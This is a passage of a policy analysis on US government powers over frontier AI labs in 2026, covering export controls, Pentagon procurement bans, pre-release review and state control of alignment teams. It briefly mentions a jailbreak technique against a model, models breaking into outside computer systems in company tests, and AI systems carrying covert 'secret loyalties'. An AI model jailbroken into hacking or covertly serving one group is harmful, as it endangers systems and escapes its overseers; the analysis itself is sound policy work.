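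Commerce has not published the legal basis for the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on these rules, and he distinguishes three things it might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so the control would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
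- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack.
- **Any use of the model from abroad.** This is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend the law to such access.

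According to Anthropic, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models. Commerce would then have to argue that the company's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous outputs, so only a complete ban would be enough. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were too weak.

Controls on weights could also hurt alignment research directly. Rozenshtein points out that they could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A company might have to bar either those people or all its researchers from using its most capable model.

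A company that sued over an export control would start at a disadvantage, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a judge to overturn an arbitrary agency decision. The company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, but it might have to do so without seeing all the evidence. However, an export control can only forbid things, so it would not give the government a copy of the weights or any computing power.

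### Exclusion from government supply chains

Two procurement laws let the government refuse to buy from a supplier it considers dangerous. One of them, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a company from contracts for sensitive national security systems. The secretary must first receive a risk assessment, decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The risk must be that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert the system. This wording fits a supplier with hidden ties to a hostile government far better than an American company that openly refuses some kinds of work.

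The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also covers civilian agencies, and it defines the risk as coming from any person, not just an adversary. The company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before an agency issues an order, though the agency can act first if it considers the matter urgent. The company can then ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

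Neither law lets officials run the company. The danger to its research would come from an order that also affected its suppliers. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Rozenshtein agreed on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication, that this was like a secondary boycott. The large cloud companies are military contractors, so such a ban could cut an AI company off from its chips. A Lawfare article argues that the designation exceeded the statute and that the required findings did not hold up. That seems right for the ban on business outside Pentagon contracts, since section 3252 is about what the Pentagon buys and what its suppliers put into those purchases.

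### Contract terms

Contracts can give the government almost anything a company will agree to, including reserved computing power, staff with security clearances or a copy of the weights on a classified network. They also avoid most of the legal doubts about compelling a company to cooperate. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which required no new legislation.

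The government can also acquire rights by paying for the work. Under standard defence terms, it gets very broad rights in software developed entirely with government money and much narrower rights in software a company developed with its own money. An alignment team that accepted military funding would therefore need to know who could use its results and for what.

A company can refuse to sign a government contract, and the government can usually end one whenever it likes. The Constitution places some limits on this bargaining. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that officials generally cannot end a contract to punish the contractor's speech on public issues, and in 2013 that they cannot use funding to dictate what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Those decisions protect a company that criticizes the Pentagon's AI policy more clearly than one that refuses to provide the product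 the Pentagon wants.

### Why the president could not simply seize a laboratory

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes. The DPA's requisition power was still in force, but the government had not used it, saying its procedures were too slow.

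Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought a president's power was strongest when acting with Congress's permission and weakest when acting against its wishes. He called the area in between, where Congress had said nothing, a "zone of twilight". A DPA order for an existing AI service would have Congress's permission, but a decree merging the AI companies into Leopold Aschenbrenner's single project would not. The companies could also argue that Congress rejected such seizures when it let the requisition power expire.

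*Youngstown* is a strong precedent, but a ruling based on it might come too late to help. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, which was fast for a case of that importance. The same delay in AI would be nearly a third of a six-month lead. A judge can also give back a steel mill more completely than a set of model weights. If officials had already copied the weights, the judge could order the copies deleted, but the company could never be sure that none remained.

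### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement rarely stops a lawful taking. The owner usually has to sue for the money afterwards, which could take years.

Model weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can. The compensation owed for taking them would depend on how the government used them. If it ran one copy on a secure military network, the company could still sell its service and might lose little. Sharing the weights with competitors in a merged national project could destroy most of their value and leave the government owing an enormous sum.

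The government may not have to compensate a company for an order that stops short of a takeover. In 1942 officials closed most American gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had never taken possession of the mines. In 1951 the Court had required compensation for a coal mine that the government seized and operated during a wartime strike. An order to halt a training run and free its chips looks more like the gold mine case. This gives a president a financial reason to control AI companies without owning them, as the soft-nationalization thesis predicts.

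### Whether models are speech

An AI company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its decisions about how a model behaves. If training choices are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled.

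A free-speech claim would be stronger against forced retraining than against the loss of computing power, since an order that takes 40% of a company's chips does not dictate what the company says. Model weights are harder to classify. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people do not read the billions of numbers in a model that way. Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could win by showing a sufficiently serious danger.

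A Defense Production Act order can bind a company, but its engineers can still resign because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude.

### A large power without standards

Rozenshtein argues that the June order showed the government had found a plausible way to switch off a frontier model but had no standards for deciding when to do so. The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, and within hours the company had withdrawn both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The government described a serious jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the government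 was responding to a special danger or punishing a company it disliked.

He wants Congress to decide whether frontier models need licences and, if they do, to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

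Standards take time, and a model that can run cyberattacks may do damage before anyone finishes assessing it. That is a good reason to let officials act first in an emergency, but the law could still require them to publish a reason and defend it within days. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is a partial attempt at such a rule. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. This trigger is clearer than anything in the June letter, but it would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

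Rozenshtein's criticism also matters for alignment. If a company knew which test results would lead to a shutdown, it could direct research towards passing those tests and, if the tests were good, towards solving the underlying problems. A company that thinks shutdowns depend on its relations with the White House has more reason to hire lobbyists.

| Power | Speed | Legal strength | Staff | Computing power | Weights |
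|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | Days to weeks | Strong for existing services, doubtful for new products | Company must assign people, who can resign | Government jobs run first | Handover doubtful unless the company already supplies copies |
| DPA allocations | Days to weeks, after Commerce finds priority orders inadequate | Broad wording, few precedents | Could shift the company's work, but people can resign | Could reserve or limit capacity | Could set conditions on use; handover untested |
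| IEEPA | Same day, after an emergency declaration | Strong for foreign property, weak for domestic research | Little direct effect | Could block foreign investment or suppliers | Could perhaps block transfers abroad |
| Export controls | Hours | Strong for weights, uncertain for remote use | Could bar foreign researchers | Could restrict chips and sites abroad | Could block foreign access, but not take a copy |
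| Supply-chain exclusion | Immediate if urgent, otherwise a month or more | Fair for government purchases, weak beyond them | Possible job losses from lost contracts | Could cut off cloud suppliers if courts allowed a wider ban | No power to take them |
| Contract terms | As fast as both sides agree | Strong once signed | Could require security clearances | Could reserve capacity | Could provide a copy |

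## What the US government did to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration used several of these powers, mostly against Anthropic. It threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, blacklisted it under two procurement laws and used an export control to force its best models off the market. It mainly made requests of other AI companies, though its treatment of Anthropic gave them a reason to agree.

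### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of their later dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were only contract terms, because Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

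Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting. The threats are hard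 to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

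Agencies began cutting off Claude that day. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited Anthropic's complaints in the press as evidence that the risk had grown. But on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

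### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in late March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its authority under the statute.

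By then the Pentagon had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI "black box". The government's only remaining complaint was that it could not trust Anthropic. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

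In the Washington case, however, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to do national security work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

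On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

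The Pentagon has a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument does not justify barring the army's other suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

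For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. The boycott was the greater danger to Anthropic's research, because it could have cut the company off from its cloud suppliers. According to Anthropic's evidence, the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, some of which would presumably have paid for chips.

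Katsas's reasoning could also lead the Pentagon to see successful alignment research as a security risk. Alignment training partly determines what a model will refuse to do, so a company that gets better at it can build in refusals that are harder to remove. Testing each model before use would address this concern only if the tests can reveal hidden behaviour, which researchers cannot yet promise.

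### A voluntary review before release

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic's Mythos model made the company harder for the US government to avoid. Anthropic announced in April that it would use the model for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use it. By mid-April the White House was discussing collaboration with Amodei, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos.

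Officials also began to consider how to check such models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that the Commerce Department already tested models voluntarily and needed no new powers. Trump cancelled one executive order on the subject, saying that it could have hurt American competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a weaker one, Executive Order 14409. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* and Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describe how it was meant to work:

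1. Within 60 days, national security agencies and other officials would create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer could ask whether its unreleased model qualified.
3. If it did, the developer could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
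4. The government and the developer would work with those partners to protect critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Axios reported that David Sacks, who still advised Trump after leaving his post as AI czar, secured the shorter period and kept the process voluntary. He also pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* predicted that the leading companies would have to take part anyway, and some evidence for this emerged within two weeks.

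### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening but kept its older models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls of its kind.

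Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use. Officials feared that a jailbreak would expose the underlying model's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak technique, which was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

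The government's fear had some basis, since Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. But if officials had found a serious flaw, they had good reason to describe it precisely so that Anthropic could fix it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order may have continued the Pentagon feud. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. He found it bizarre that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would deny the models to Britain.

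The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two stages. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic confirmed this the same day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

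Anthropic made concessions, adding safeguards before Lutnick lifted the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said the two sides had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He was using the word politically, and a model could be aligned in that sense while still pursuing aims its developers never intended.

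OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI also said government control of access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

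Officials then began deciding which organizations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC reported this in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The article also reported that a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

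Large AI companies had already read the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It also excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, so it does little about Chinese systems such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

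Critics call the result de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so officials don't need to threaten them. The center worries that a president could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election. The right-leaning James Madison Institute had already given a similar warning that any licensing power would become a political tool.

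In the administration's defense, its order rules out mandatory licensing. The administration also has a sensible reason to classify the hacking tests, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train models to pass. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests secret while publishing a rough threshold, so developers would at least know whether the review applies to them.

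The events of June support the critics. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove, and Anthropic then lost the use of its models for 18 days. OpenAI did as the government asked and had clearance 12 days later. A company comparing those results would probably cooperate. But both cases came before the framework existed, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials have since become more predictable or are just saying less publicly.

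### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed tests in which their models got into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
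- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord imposes no legal duty, though its text mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

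The accord has more to do with alignment than any other step the government took in 2026, because it covers what companies do during training as well as what they release. A company that took it seriously would have to assign people and AI labour to monitoring. But the accord's four layers do not set how much computing power a company should spend on alignment, and a company that does the minimum faces no penalty. Good auditors could make the accord very useful if companies let them see enough and boards act on their reports.

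### Public shares and the new Congress

The most direct proposals for public control, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and the partnership that Trump has talked about, have made less progress. Only the bill would give the public a direct say over research.

Democrats won control of both houses in November, but with too few seats to pass such a bill over Trump's objections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. So if the government acquires shares in an AI company before 2029, it will probably be through a deal that Trump likes, perhaps one like the deal that gave him a special stake in U.S. Steel.

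Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects hearings and subpoenas from January on three subjects that bear on the events of 2026:

- **The Commerce Department.** Lawmakers will probably ask about chip exports, and about the independence and staffing of the department's AI testing body, which now has "super intelligence" in its name.
- **The Pentagon.** They are likely to examine the limits on military AI and whether relations with AI developers influenced purchases.
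- **The companies.** They may ask how developers test models before release and what financial ties they have to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

A subpoena might reveal the framework or the evidence behind the June directive. Legislation could have more lasting effects, though it would not necessarily reduce state control. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Such a law would make arbitrary orders harder to issue, but explicit authority from Congress would be easier to defend in court and would pass to every later president.

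### How quickly control came and went

| Action | Time to take effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban and contractor boycott, 27 February | Hours | A judge blocked both after four weeks and ruled against them after six months |
| Pentagon exclusion, March | Immediate | An appeals court upheld it 200 days after Anthropic sued; rehearing request pending |
| Pre-release review, 2 June | 60 days to prepare | Still in place, with its terms secret |
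| Export control, 12 June | Hours | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June | Same day | Officials cleared a broad launch after 12 days |
| Accord, 29 September | Depends on each company | Still in place, without legal force |

The government can stop a company from selling a model much faster than a court can usually respond. Lin's first order took four weeks, and the June directive lasted less than three weeks. Commerce withdrew the directive after Anthropic offered concessions.

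The government's harshest orders mostly did not last, but the voluntary arrangements did. Even after the directive was withdrawn, Anthropic's promise to give officials early access to its models remained. This fits the soft-nationalization thesis reasonably well, since officials now see more of what companies are about to release and have some informal power over when they release it.

However, some evidence suggests that the government was not moving steadily towards control. Trump rejected the stricter executive order, accepted a shorter review than an earlier draft had proposed, did not restrict open models and told companies to police themselves. A government preparing to take over the industry would probably have behaved differently. Much of what the government did looks like an improvised response to a contract dispute, a model that was unexpectedly good at hacking and a series of embarrassing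 incidents.

None of this came close to seizure. In the public record, officials did not take model weights, appoint managers or reserve an AI company's computing power. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not invoke it. The government's main punishment in February was to stop being a customer and to tell its contractors to do the same.

### Limits on release and control of research

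The government mostly restricted who could use finished models, not what companies did with them in their own research. If a company uses a new model for internal AI research for four months before releasing it, and officials examine it for the last 30 days, the model will have done three months of research before the review begins.

Blocking a release might even speed up that research for a while. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research. If a ban frees a third of the chips that serve customers, research could grow from 40% of the total to 60%, an increase of half. Anthropic probably gained much less than this in June, because customers could switch to its older models, which also need chips. A long ban would also reduce the revenue that pays for future research.

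Officials still influenced research indirectly. The June directive covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, and the dedicated teams the company promised move some staff towards problems the government cares about. The retraining that the Pentagon might have demanded in February would have changed the model itself. After Katsas's ruling, a company that wants defence contracts has a commercial reason to train its models to refuse less.

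Tucker (2026) writes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the confidential review process could influence how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. Executive Order 14409 requires a test of hacking ability, which gives companies more reason to work on safeguards against misuse than on alignment. Outsiders could not easily tell if companies moved AI labour from alignment to these safeguards, because the government has published neither the test nor the score that makes a model subject to review.

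## Whether alignment teams would keep working under state control

Most of the US government's restrictions in 2026 applied to finished models, but the June export order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That makes the order the closest thing to a test of how state control would affect alignment researchers. A takeover would go much further, and could change who manages the researchers, what they may publish and whether they want to stay.

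### Fourteen days without the best model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let foreign staff use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after a 14-day ban, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until the end of the month, but it was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, so researchers probably cared more about regaining Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the rules again.

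The best-documented effect is confusion. Managers first told staff that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a major vulnerability, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Six days after the order, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and described being in a holding pattern. These accounts don't measure how much research was lost. Older Claude models kept working, so a foreign researcher could still use them, though they were somewhat less capable, to write code and run experiments.

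Alignment researchers may have lost more than most of their colleagues, because they often study the newest model itself. They cannot find out whether Mythos hides its intentions by studying an older model. Such an order can also cover indirect use. Greenberg Traurig warns that it may count as an export if a foreign employee reaches the model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes requests to it. A company that had built its research tools on its best model might have to lock foreign staff out of those tools too.

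The ban lasted two weeks, which is too short to show whether people would leave. Kahn reported that within hours of the order, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Dean Ball speculated that safety-minded staff at Anthropic might welcome anything that slowed AI down.

The threat has continued since the ban ended. Anthropic warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" in its October filing to sell shares (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that building frontier models might become illegal if the government applied the June rule to every company, because so many foreigners work on them.

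### How many people a citizenship rule would remove

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). A citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than that, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Export rules also normally exempt permanent residents.

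Visa records give a much lower figure. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 people at Anthropic for H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers, equal to about 7% of the company's staff in June. But some of those people will have left, and other foreign nationals work in the United States on different visas. The true share of foreign nationals on alignment teams could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

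Chinese citizens would have the most trouble. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security notes that existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. A company would have to apply for a licence for each Chinese citizen and keep them away from the controlled work while it waited.

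A state-run project would probably require security clearances, which are stricter than export rules. Ordinary clearances go only to US citizens. The investigation for the highest levels can take many months, so Americans on the team would lose time too.

The invented baseline project shows how this could waste AI labour even if nobody interferes with the chips. Its AIs do 10,000 hours of alignment work a month, half of it usable. Suppose a team of 50 people checks all of this work, with each person covering 200 hours of it a month, and that unchecked work is worthless. The government then excludes the 20 foreign members and makes the 30 Americans wait six months for clearances before they can work. Over a year, useful hours fall from 60,000 to 18,000. If the Americans keep working during their investigations, the total is 36,000. If the foreign members also return after three months of individual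 vetting, it is 54,000.

A single employee who copied the model weights for a foreign government could erase the project's whole lead, but nationality may not be a good way to identify that person. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, accepts tighter controls in sensitive areas but calls sweeping exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", partly because it pushes talent elsewhere. Just Security likewise favours judging people by their contacts and conduct.

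### What a government could not seize

Even a team whose members all had clearances might not work well for a government that had forced its way in. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. Labs have no settled recipe for a good model, so they rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd result deserves a week of investigation and which colleague will know why an old training run failed. A government can take the chips and the code, but it cannot make people share that knowledge or try hard.

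The essay describes a fictional dispute in which the Pentagon eventually compels Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without its refusals. Work slows before anyone resigns, because people stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The new version takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to quit, and whose work the order has interfered with most directly. Their departures force reorganisations that slow other teams. Investors become alarmed, the government rescues the company in return for board seats and classified projects, and security clearances divide the remaining staff. The government ends up in control of the company, but by then the company has fallen behind.

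This is a thought experiment, and events have not followed it closely so far. Investors stayed with Anthropic after the Pentagon's threats in February, and by June a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is what makes people leave in the scenario.

Google DeepMind is a better test of whether researchers resign over principle. About 600 of its employees signed a letter opposing a Pentagon contract, and Google signed the contract anyway. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi observes that the employees would have mattered only if they had been willing to strike or quit, which didn't happen. Staff had more power at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within five days. But they were defending a popular chief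 executive and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft. A few dozen alignment researchers who objected to a government's plans would have less leverage.

The claim about tacit knowledge is better supported, because governments have lost know-how even without coercing anyone. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. Around 2000 it needed more but could not make it, and recovering the method took years. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

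AI companies keep far better records than that. Their methods exist largely as code and saved experiments, and each task they hand to an AI agent can leave a transcript. Just Security recommends that labs log all inputs to and outputs from their internal models, for security reasons. New managers could use those logs to reconstruct much of what departed researchers had been doing, but the logs would be less help in deciding what to try next. jhallard's argument is therefore strongest for alignment research that depends on judgment, which is also where outsiders would find it hardest to tell that the work had got worse.

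### Running a laboratory without its staff

Automation could remove this obstacle to a takeover. jhallard raises this objection to the essay's own thesis and credits Herbie Bradley with highlighting it. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may break under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a great many AI systems looks more like a defence contractor. Governments can replace executives, regulate them or make them personally liable. A government could therefore wait until the lab no longer depended on its staff and then take control without the lab falling behind the frontier, which the essay calls "nationalization by patience".

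Governments cannot yet replace alignment researchers with AI systems, because those systems still need people to supervise their research. Alignment may also be one of the last fields to lose its human experts, since its results are hard to judge. jhallard thinks the last 50 people working at a lab might keep their influence indefinitely.

If the staff do become replaceable, the alignment window benefits little. Besides adding labour, researchers notice when a safety result is weak, and they can refuse to sign a report or tell somebody outside. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that secret loyalties, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group, are easier to install undetected when few independent people have the expertise to expose them. An automated lab with a handful of managers would have very few such people. It might do more alignment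 research than ever, all of it aimed at making AI obey whoever controlled the lab.

AI systems could take over some of the objecting. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them whoever was in charge, and it could not be threatened with the loss of a visa, as a foreign researcher could. But the lab's managers would control that training.

### What happened at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of scientists doing excellent work under tight government control. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to make the laboratory's scientists army officers. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military rank would interfere with scientific debate. Groves agreed to start with a civilian laboratory under a contract with the University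 of California and to militarise it later, but he never did. Bacher joined on the condition that his acceptance letter would serve as his resignation on the day the army took over.

The scientists kept a civilian employer, and they also kept talking to each other. Groves wanted to divide the work into compartments so that nobody knew more than necessary, but Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientific staff discussed the whole problem, because he thought they would solve it faster that way.

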